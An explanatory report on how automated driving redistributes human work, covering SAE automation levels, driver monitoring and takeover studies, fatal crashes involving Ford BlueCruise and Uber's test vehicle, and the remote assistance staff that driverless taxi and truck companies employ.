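# Human roles and new demands created by automated driving and driverless transport

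## Who does what when a vehicle drives itself?

Automated driving uses sensors, computers and software to steer, brake, accelerate and monitor the road in place of a person. It reaches the public in two main forms. Some private cars have features that take over part or all of the driving while somebody sits behind the wheel. Driverless vehicles carry passengers or freight with nobody on board whose job is to drive or supervise. People still work on both kinds of trip. A driver watches over a car that steers itself, and a driverless taxi that stops at a row of orange cones may depend on an employee in an office many miles away. Whether automation removes human work from road transport or moves it to other people and places depends partly on what counts as a driver's work, which includes much more than steering.

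Driverless services are still small next to ordinary traffic, but they are growing fast. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads in the United States. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also reports a goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Most of the cars are in a few places. Bloomberg estimates put more than 1,200 around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only some dozens each in Denver and San Antonio (relayed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of service area in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By mid-November it operated in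 15 US cities, but California had barred it from the state's freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo has also restricted freeway trips in its other markets, and it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained employee in the car. These counts exclude the driverless taxis that Chinese companies run and the driverless trucks that haul freight on some American highways.

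### What each level leaves to a person

Engineers and lawmakers classify automated vehicles on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The scale is defined in SAE's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (current edition September 2026). At level 0 the person does all the driving. At level 1 a feature handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, but a person has to supervise continually and step in when necessary. At level 3 an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, performs the whole driving task while engaged. The person may stop watching the road but has to drive again after an alert called a takeover request or after an evident malfunction. A level 4 ADS, like a level 3 one, works only under defined conditions, but it doesn't need a person to take over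 to keep the risk down. A level 5 system would drive in all the conditions that humans can manage. Waymo's cars are at level 4, as Božović explains in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026).

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has a shorter version for the public. At level 2 "you drive, you monitor"; at level 3 you must be available to take over; at level 4 "you ride".

SAE's own short descriptions used to be less helpful on this point. The previous edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), labelled levels 2, 3 and 4 "partial", "conditional" and "high" driving automation, which tells a person in the driver's seat very little about what to do there. The new descriptions spell out, for levels 1 to 5, whether somebody must supervise or drive. (SAE cautions that they are still only descriptions; the definitions proper are longer.)

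For the person behind the wheel, the big change comes between levels 2 and 3. In a 2021 interview with SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, one of the people behind the standard rejected marketing terms such as "Level 2-Plus", saying "There are no in-betweens!" Either the ADS performs the complete driving task, which frees the person to do other things, or the person is still driving. The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in the next village.

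SAE assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, not how the person behaves. A driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The levels therefore describe what designers expect of people and are not evidence of what people do or understand. In a survey cited in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), 92% of consumers in Europe thought that self-driving cars were already on sale, at a time when no level 3 car had yet reached the market there.

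The difference between levels 3 and 4 is subtler, and it matters more for where the human work goes. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that a person in a level 3 vehicle must drive when prompted to maintain safety, while a person in a level 4 vehicle may have to drive to reach their destination. If a level 4 vehicle has no driver controls, some destinations are out of reach. A system can therefore meet the definition of level 4 and still need human help to finish its trips.

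### A trip across town

Suppose a driverless taxi picks up a passenger at home and sets off for a railway station. On the way, the ADS performs what technical standards call the dynamic driving task. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides this task into controlling the vehicle's motion, planning manoeuvres, making the vehicle conspicuous when necessary, and detecting, classifying and responding to objects and events. Choosing the station as the destination is not part of the task.

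The taxi's designers built the system for particular conditions, called its operational design domain. The domain might be mapped city streets by day and night, in rain but not in snow.

Halfway to the station, a construction crew has closed the lane and laid out cones that lead into the oncoming lane. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case. If the site lies outside the operational design domain, a fallback must follow, which is the response to leaving that domain or to a failure that affects the driving. In a level 4 taxi, the ADS carries out the fallback itself and brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Here the taxi could pull in at the kerb before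 the cones, which should leave the passenger safe but short of the station. A remote assistant may then look at the camera images and advise the vehicle on a way through, while the ADS continues to steer and brake.

In a level 3 car, the same cones would trigger a takeover request, and the person in the driver's seat would perform the fallback. That person also decides whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition, according to the copy of SAE's role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, gives a snowstorm as another example of what could trigger such an alert. In a level 2 car there is no handover, because the driver has been driving all along and should have seen the cones.

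Stopping is often a safe default, but Brettin and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition can still carry more risk than society accepts. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. The level 4 division, in which the system looks after safety and people only help the vehicle reach its destination, therefore holds as long as the vehicle can find a good place to stop and stop in time. The Waymo cars on Highway 101 did not stop in time and drove into the closed zone.

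### The rest of a taxi driver's job

SAE's levels cover only the driving task. Kim and colleagues report a criticism by Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) that the scale suggests a linear progression, in which each step of automation directly replaces more of the human's tasks. A human taxi driver's day is a useful check on that view because so much of it falls outside the scale. The table shows who does each part of the job in a car with a level 2 feature, a car with a level 3 feature and a driverless taxi.

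| Part of the job | Level 2, feature on | Level 3, ADS engaged | Driverless taxi (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road | The feature steers and controls speed; the driver watches constantly and corrects it | The ADS, until a takeover request or an evident malfunction | The ADS |
| Judging odd situations, such as a half-closed street | The driver | The ADS within its design limits; otherwise the person in the driver's seat, after a takeover request | The ADS where it can; otherwise a remote assistant advises it |
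| Obeying police gestures | The driver | The ADS if its designers provided for them; otherwise the person in the driver's seat | The ADS where it can; otherwise a remote assistant interprets the gesture |
| Helping passengers | The driver | The person in the driver's seat | Support staff, by voice link; passengers load their own bags |
| Dealing with a crash | The driver stops, calls for help and gives details | The person in the driver's seat | The ADS stops the vehicle; remote staff make the calls; first responders and a company crew handle the vehicle |
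| Cleaning and refuelling or charging | The driver or owner | The driver or owner | Depot workers |

In the last column, only the top row has no person in it. The ADS handles what it can of the unusual situations and the gestures, and a person handles the rest. Shi and colleagues include interpreting other road users' hand gestures in the work a remote person may do for an ADS. They class talking to passengers and managing the fleet as a different kind of remote work, unrelated to the vehicle's motion. Passengers now handle their own luggage, and the work goes undone if they cannot lift a suitcase.

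Driverless taxis also divide up the job of a cab driver. A driver who hears that a passenger feels sick can pick a place to pull over, open the door and clean the seat afterwards. In a driverless taxi, these tasks may be split between the ADS, a support worker and a depot crew, and somebody has to arrange in advance how information passes between them.

The table shows who does each task but not how long they spend on it, so it does not indicate how much human work remains. If a remote assistant spends twenty seconds on a trip that used to occupy a driver for half an hour, most of the labour has gone, even though a person still appears in the row. The remaining work consists largely of whatever engineers could not automate, or did not find worth automating.

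### Bainbridge's ironies

Long before driverless taxis, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described what happens when designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) covers chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate the role. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble. They also still leave the operator the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, and little thought may have gone into supporting them.

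People usually keep two duties, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that automation removes the practice that taking over requires. Manual skill decays without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust a control and when. After months of watching a screen, an experienced worker may overcorrect as a novice would, and then be unable to tell whether something is wrong with the process or the correction was bad. Yet takeovers happen when something unusual is going on, so the person should be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment.

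Knowledge decays as well, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual workers, and that later generations would never acquire them. People also need to know the current state of the process. Workers in manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act quickly after a long period of automatic control has only minimal information to go on, as does a remote assistant who first deals with a taxi after it has stopped at the cones.

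Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making people write down the readings does not solve the problem, since they can copy numbers without taking them in. A more basic difficulty is that a company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check that it is doing the job well.

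Bainbridge suggested that workers control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. She also suggested that the system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. She contrasted this with an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something has to stabilise. A road vehicle falls in between because it can stop, but stopping in a live traffic lane is risky.

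Bainbridge's argument fits levels 2 and 3 better than it fits driverless taxis. She presented no evidence about cars, and her main case is one person overseeing one automated process. A level 2 driver, who monitors the system, and a level 3 user, who stands by to take over, are in much the same position. In a driverless taxi, nobody on board has to take the wheel, and a remote assistant who serves many vehicles may deal with odd situations all day. Bainbridge allowed for something like this when she observed that frequent alarms give a person plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it. But remote assistants get this practice only while the vehicles need help often, and every operating company is trying to make them need it less. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment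 in training the humans who do.

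## What must the person in the driver's seat still do?

People do three different jobs behind the wheel of an automated vehicle. A level 2 driver supervises the system and may have to act without warning. A level 3 user stands by for a takeover request, which should come before they have to act. A safety driver is an employee who rides in a test vehicle that nobody has yet shown to be safe and intervenes if the ADS fails, until the company decides that the vehicle can go without one. The jobs are easy to confuse because all three people may sit for an hour with their hands in their laps.

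### Watching a car that seldom fails

A level 2 driver must look, judge and occasionally correct. Bainbridge doubted that people could stay watchful in this way for long, and later research gives little reason for more optimism. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cites decades of studies from several industries and concludes that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation and prone to complacency.

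Drivers' growing trust in the automation adds to the problem, though that trust is partly reasonable. Suppose a level 2 feature needs correcting once every 2,000 miles. Someone who drives 40 miles a day with it on will go about 50 days between corrections. If engineers make the feature ten times as reliable, the gap grows to about 500 days. On nearly all of those days, the driver can look at a phone without bad consequences. So as the feature improves, the driver has less reason to watch the road on any given day, even though a failure is still just as dangerous.

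On real roads, drivers handle phones and dashboard screens more in level 2 mode than when they drive manually, according to studies that the NTSB cites, the latest from 2025. Other studies found that they also look away from the road for longer. Some of this inattention is involuntary mind-wandering, but some is deliberate. In a crash at Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone while the car steered. An alert may help a driver whose mind has wandered, but one who has decided to watch a film may look for a way round it.

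A driver whose attention wanders loses situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. Regaining it takes longer than looking up. A driver who looks up from a screen has to find the lorry coming up on the left, which an attentive driver would already know about, then judge its speed and decide what to do.

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

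In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at motorway speeds, eight days apart. Both were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's level 2 system. Three people died. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away before impact.

The first crash happened at night on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when the Ford hit a Honda that was stationary in the centre lane. A driver-monitoring camera in the Ford recorded where the driver was looking, so the NTSB could reconstruct the five seconds before impact. He had been following navigation directions to a charging station. He looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car was travelling at 74.7 mph and covered about 167 metres in those five seconds, during which he looked at the road for a total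 of one second.

The board concluded that none of his three glances at the road was long enough for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard. In a glance that short, a driver may see a car without noticing that it is standing still. He had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, so he probably also missed the warning when a car ahead of him quickly changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

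The Ford did not brake, partly because Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach the level of confidence needed to act in these conditions. That left the driver as the main safeguard against hitting a stopped car. It is hard to supervise a system well without knowing which failures to expect, yet the owner's manual did not specifically mention that cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

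The second crash, in Philadelphia, had more causes. The driver was impaired by alcohol and perhaps cannabis, and was doing about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Ford's cars can adjust their speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without that function, and even with it they could set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The camera log shows the driver facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. One image, taken two seconds before impact, shows a rectangular object in her left hand, at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB judged that she was probably using her phone.

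### What driver monitoring can catch

Carmakers monitor level 2 drivers in two main ways. A sensor in the steering column detects slight turns of the wheel, and a camera tracks the driver's eyes and head. The steering sensor is the weaker method because a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road. Some drivers have fooled it by hanging a weight on the wheel, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, now includes this in its tests. Ford uses both methods in a hands-on version of BlueCruise, which displays a warning after 15 seconds without steering input. In hands-free mode, it uses only the camera.

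A camera gives more direct information, but much depends on the rules engineers set for it. Ford's system started its alerts after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. It therefore rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, throughout the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash. For the Philadelphia case, NTSB investigators put a volunteer in a similar car, matched the driver's posture and had him look at a phone held on top of the steering wheel. The system recorded every glance at the phone as a look through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see anything between the wheel and the windscreen.

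Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter rules for its top ratings. The table compares them with those in the two Fords.

| What the system checks | The Fords in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's rules for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away from the road | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
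| Forward look that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver would probably have broken the ten-second rule. Another alert might not have saved the person in the Honda, though, because the driver had already received two, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and had gone back to the screen after each. A distraction camera would not have detected that the Philadelphia driver was drunk. Ford has a separate feature that monitors for drowsiness, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it can't run while the car steers.

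The NTSB, which can recommend rules but not impose them, wants NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new level 2 cars. The monitoring system would have to add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

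Two crashes cannot show whether level 2 features make driving safer or more dangerous overall. Insurers are well placed to find out because they know what equipment each car has and which cars produce claims. In 2024, the IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence from Nissan and BMW cars that partial automation prevents crashes. The IIHS classed partial automation as a convenience feature. It views automatic emergency braking much more favourably, but the two are easy to confuse because the same cars usually have both.

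Official US crash counts are not much help in judging how safe level 2 features are. NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes in which a level 2 feature was in use. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. These counts are not a safety ranking, because they depend partly on how each company learns of crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that source. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

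A more basic gap is that carmakers don't have to report how many miles people drive with these features on. The board asked NHTSA in 2017 to require this, and in 2026 it closed the request, judging that NHTSA had not acted acceptably. Without the mileage, nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate and compare it with the rate for ordinary driving on the same roads.

### How long does a takeover take?

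A level 3 user gets a takeover request, which should be better than having to spot the hazard unaided, but it is hard to decide how early the request must come. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In nearly all of them, a volunteer sat in a driving simulator while the simulated car drove itself, often with something to read or a game to play. Then an alert came on or a hazard appeared, and the researchers timed how long the person took to brake, steer or press a button. The average times for 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

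Much of that range comes from how much time people had. The slowest average comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, participants who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. In studies that tested both a long and a short time budget, the long one added 1.35 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between what drivers can do and what they are motivated to do: given time, people check their mirrors and settle into the seat before they take the wheel. A slow takeover may therefore be a careful one, and the researchers advise designers not to aim simply for low times.

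Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. Looking at a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds, which suggests that much of the delay comes from putting the device down and moving the hands. Listening to something or doing mental work had no clear effect on the average takeover time. (The meta-analysis *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, based on 42 papers, also separates tasks by their demands on eyes, ears, hands and mind.) Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, and having their eyes closed delayed them by 1.19 seconds, but five or fewer studies support each of those figures. Age made no consistent difference.

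With practice, people responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. This makes the averages harder to apply to real cars, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same participants under more than one condition. Volunteers in a laboratory also expect something to happen, while the owner of a reliable level 3 car may get a first urgent request after months of uneventful trips, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about.

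### Touching the controls and driving well

All these times end at the driver's first action. Several experiments counted a takeover as soon as the driver had turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A person can do that without knowing what is in the next lane. Some studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found quick responses that were also dangerous, with severe braking or steering, especially when time was short or the person was mentally busy. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted.

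Estimates of how long people need to take over well are longer and less certain. Radlmayr and Bengler reviewed eleven studies in 2015 and considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues looked at 17 studies in 2017 and thought 10 seconds adequate, but warned that the driver's state and the traffic could change the answer. Liang (2025) credits the 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues with showing that people take over more slowly but better when they have more time. The meta-analysis supports only the first part of that claim, because it measured time and not quality; the evidence on quality comes from the smaller reviews. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any safe time budget from their data. Crashes depend on the slowest people, such as someone who has fallen asleep, and an average reveals little about them.

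At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres every second. It covers 98 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and another 48 metres if the driver is holding a phone. It travels 253 metres in seven seconds and about 361 metres in a 10-second handover.

During those 361 metres the ADS has to keep driving competently, since the person is not yet fit to do so. (Liability for a crash in the meantime depends on the country's law.) The ADS also has to identify the problem 361 metres in advance. This is easy when a mapped motorway is about to end, but if a mattress has just fallen off a van, the ADS cannot give ten seconds' notice and must itself brake or steer round the mattress. Takeover requests are therefore best suited to foreseeable limits, and the more surprises a level 3 system leaves to the person, the closer that person's job comes to the constant supervision of level 2. Zhang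 and colleagues suggest giving people more time through longer-range sensors or vehicles that warn each other by radio.

### Level 3 cars on the market

Few drivers have been able to do any of this outside a simulator. Mercedes-Benz began selling a level 3 system called Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with one for its 7 Series in 2024. Both companies restricted the feature to motorways and a limited range of speeds. Mercedes reportedly left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. Carmakers can add or drop the option at each model change and offer it only in some countries, so buyers have to check the particular car and market.

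Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road, and the company plans its first "eyes-off" system for 2028, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). Most people who buy an automated car must therefore still supervise it.

### The safety driver in Tempe

The people whom companies pay to supervise driverless technology during tests do not always do better than motorists. The best-known example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking her bicycle across a street. The road was dry and had street lighting. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been operating the vehicle for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental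 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, which the board adopted in November 2019.

The ADS had detected Herzberg. This timeline follows the board's findings as reported in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, Smart Cities Dive and, for the last second and a half, *Blind Spot*.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
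| 5.6 seconds | The ADS detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | The ADS kept changing its classification of her and reset its tracking each time, so it did not predict her path |
| 1.5 seconds | She was partly in the Volvo's lane; the ADS planned to steer round her as if she were standing still |
| A few milliseconds later | The ADS identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan |
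| 1.2 seconds | The ADS recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 seconds | The ADS alerted Vasquez that it was slowing down; she then grabbed the wheel |

According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically. This may be defensible in a test vehicle, but it left emergencies to the safety driver, Vasquez, and the vehicle gave her no usable warning of this one. At 40 mph, a car travels less than 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, and the quickest average response in Zhang and colleagues' collection was 0.69 seconds. Vasquez could have prevented the crash only by watching the road the whole time, as a level 2 driver must.

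Video from inside the car shows her looking down for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Nineteen minutes is within the half-hour for which people can stay vigilant in laboratory conditions, so a gradual decline in vigilance is unlikely to be the main explanation. The phone is a better explanation, though trust in the vehicle may have made using it seem harmless.

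Uber had also made the job harder to do well. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each test vehicle from two to one, while a competitor, General Motors' Cruise, was using two. A second employee can help watch the road and discourage the driver from watching a video. Fortune reports that the unit that ran the tests had no formal safety plan and no separate safety division. The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers and for doing too little about complacency. Uber later told the board that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

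Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the person in the driver's seat, with negligent homicide and brought no criminal charge against Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). It's hard to argue that she did her job, but the outcome gives some support to Bainbridge's complaint about the duties designers leave to people.

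### Is driver assistance a route to driverless cars?

Some companies hope that level 2 systems will need human supervision only temporarily. Tesla trains its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, on data from customers' cars and aims to eventually remove the need for a driver. Until then, customers correct the car's mistakes and remain legally responsible.

Waymo rejects the idea of improving a level 2 system until it is driverless. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this approach a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it. The company argues that a system matures only when it alone is responsible for driving, and that people may unconsciously smooth over the situations it most needs to learn from. This argument has some merit. Suppose a driver sees a cyclist wobble and brakes early.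 The trip ends safely, but the recording does not show what the car would have done a second later. Engineers can simulate the missing second, but they must then rely on the simulation to model both the car and the cyclist correctly.

Waymo's post did not name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets it as aimed at Tesla. A year after starting its robotaxi service, Tesla confirmed 380,000 miles without supervision, about as many as Waymo drives in a day. Tesla's supporters would answer, according to Electrek, that the company is close to software that can handle unfamiliar places and situations in general, and will then quickly overtake Waymo. On this view, the small number of driverless miles so far does not matter, because Tesla's large fleet of supervised cars will produce the breakthrough. Electrek sees no clear evidence that this is happening, but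 does not claim to know whether Waymo is right.

Companies also disagree about how to build the software. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands and which the companies say are capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. The choice of software does not determine whether a company starts with driver assistance or tests without customers at the wheel.

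Waymo has an obvious interest in both arguments because, as Axios points out, a standard that requires years of driverless experience favours the company that already has it. Waymo's 200 million miles are good evidence that a purpose-built system can work, but much weaker evidence that Tesla's approach cannot. Axios considers the question open because rapid advances in AI could still produce a faster path. Until then, Tesla relies on a great many untrained people to do the kind of monitoring that Vasquez was paid to do.

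## What do remote workers do for a driverless vehicle?

A vehicle without a safety driver can still encounter situations that its automated driving system handles badly, so people must help from elsewhere. Some drive out to stuck vehicles. Others work at desks, often in another state, and see the street through the vehicle's cameras. How much control these remote workers have over the vehicle depends on the company.

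### Advising, driving and watching

SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving in its 2021 definitions, quoted by Shi and colleagues. A remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip when its automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving task in real time, for example by steering and braking from a distance.

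It isn't always obvious whether a person is providing remote assistance or driving remotely. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by where the person's input enters the vehicle's software, rather than by the equipment on the desk, which they consider a poor guide. An ADS senses its surroundings, plans a path, and then acts through the controllers for the steering, throttle and brakes. Input that goes straight to the controllers is remote driving, while input that only informs the sensing or planning is remote assistance, because the ADS still performs the driving task. Suppose a car stops short of a dark patch on the road, and a remote worker with a steering wheel on the desk holds the wheel straight. If the software interprets this as confirmation that the patch is only a shadow, and then plans how to proceed, the worker has provided assistance, even though it looked like driving.

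Many researchers add remote monitoring as a third kind of remote work. Shi and colleagues leave it out because people can watch effectively only if they know what to look for and what to do about it, so watching is part of one of the other two jobs. A remote driver has to watch constantly, but a remote assistant doesn't as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain. If the assistant allows the ADS to drive through an area where it has detected an object, the vehicle may leave that domain, and the ADS may no longer avoid collisions reliably. The assistant must then keep watching for those few seconds, much as a safety driver does.

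Someone also has to manage the whole fleet. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) give this job to a fleet manager, who watches for vehicles that behave oddly, keeps the fleet charged and on schedule, and passes driving problems to a colleague who handles one vehicle at a time. Understanding one vehicle's situation takes too much attention to combine with watching all the others. The framework also includes remote intervention, which covers commands that are neither advice nor driving, such as ordering a safe stop or releasing a stopped vehicle.

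### One request, step by step

Some of the most detailed public descriptions of this work come from letters that seven companies wrote in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who was investigating the work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. The other replies came from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

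Suppose the driverless taxi that meets a row of cones on its way to the station is a Waymo car. The ADS would send a request, and Waymo's software would assign it to a free remote assistant certified for that type of question. Meanwhile, the ADS decides whether to keep driving or wait. According to Waymo's letter, it usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Motional describes a more cautious routine, in which the vehicle first stops safely and then sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan.

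The assistant looks at the images and replies. Some of Waymo's requests are simple checks of whether the cabin is empty or clean, while harder ones require a path around an obstacle. At Motional, the assistant can approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". The signal itself takes well under a second, so most of that time must be spent assigning, reading and answering the request. The assistant then returns to a pool and may get the next request from a different car.

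The ADS compares the advice with what its sensors detect and accepts, delays or rejects it. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, then rejoins the road after the assistant proposes it.

If a remote worker's answer doesn't come or doesn't help, an Aurora truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send somebody out to it. German law sets out a similar sequence. A "technical supervisor" can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or suggest another, but the vehicle must still check it. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the supervisor must find out what triggered it and whether it was necessary before the vehicle may move on.

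Much of the companies' safety case for remote assistance depends on the vehicle checking the advice before acting on it. All seven assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. This is believable when the sensors can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is less convincing when the ADS has requested help because it cannot interpret what it detects. If it cannot tell whether a police officer is waving it on or telling it to stop, it has little to check the answer against. In Austin, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

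### What the seven companies allow

The table compares the companies' own descriptions of their remote staff. A dash means that the company gave Markey no shift length.

| Company | Direct control of the vehicle | Other help | Location | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None | Information and advice when a truck requests it | Texas and Pennsylvania | 12 hours, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | None | Suggests driving choices or approves the vehicle's own | Michigan | About 8 hours, with 80 minutes of breaks |
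| Motional | None | Approves the vehicle's plan or suggests another path | Nevada | – |
| Nuro | None | "Limited, structured input" | United States | – |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Advice, path changes, short nudges, talking to riders | Texas and California | 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks |
| Waymo | None, apart from a 2 mph tool never used outside training | Answers questions and suggests paths | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | About 9 hours |
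| Zoox | None | Assesses the scene and suggests paths | United States | – |

Tesla differs most from the rest. As a last resort, its remote staff may take temporary control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph, although Tesla writes elsewhere in its letter that direct input can begin only from a standstill. This lets staff move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. By Shi and colleagues' test this is remote driving, though it is slow and, according to Tesla, rare.

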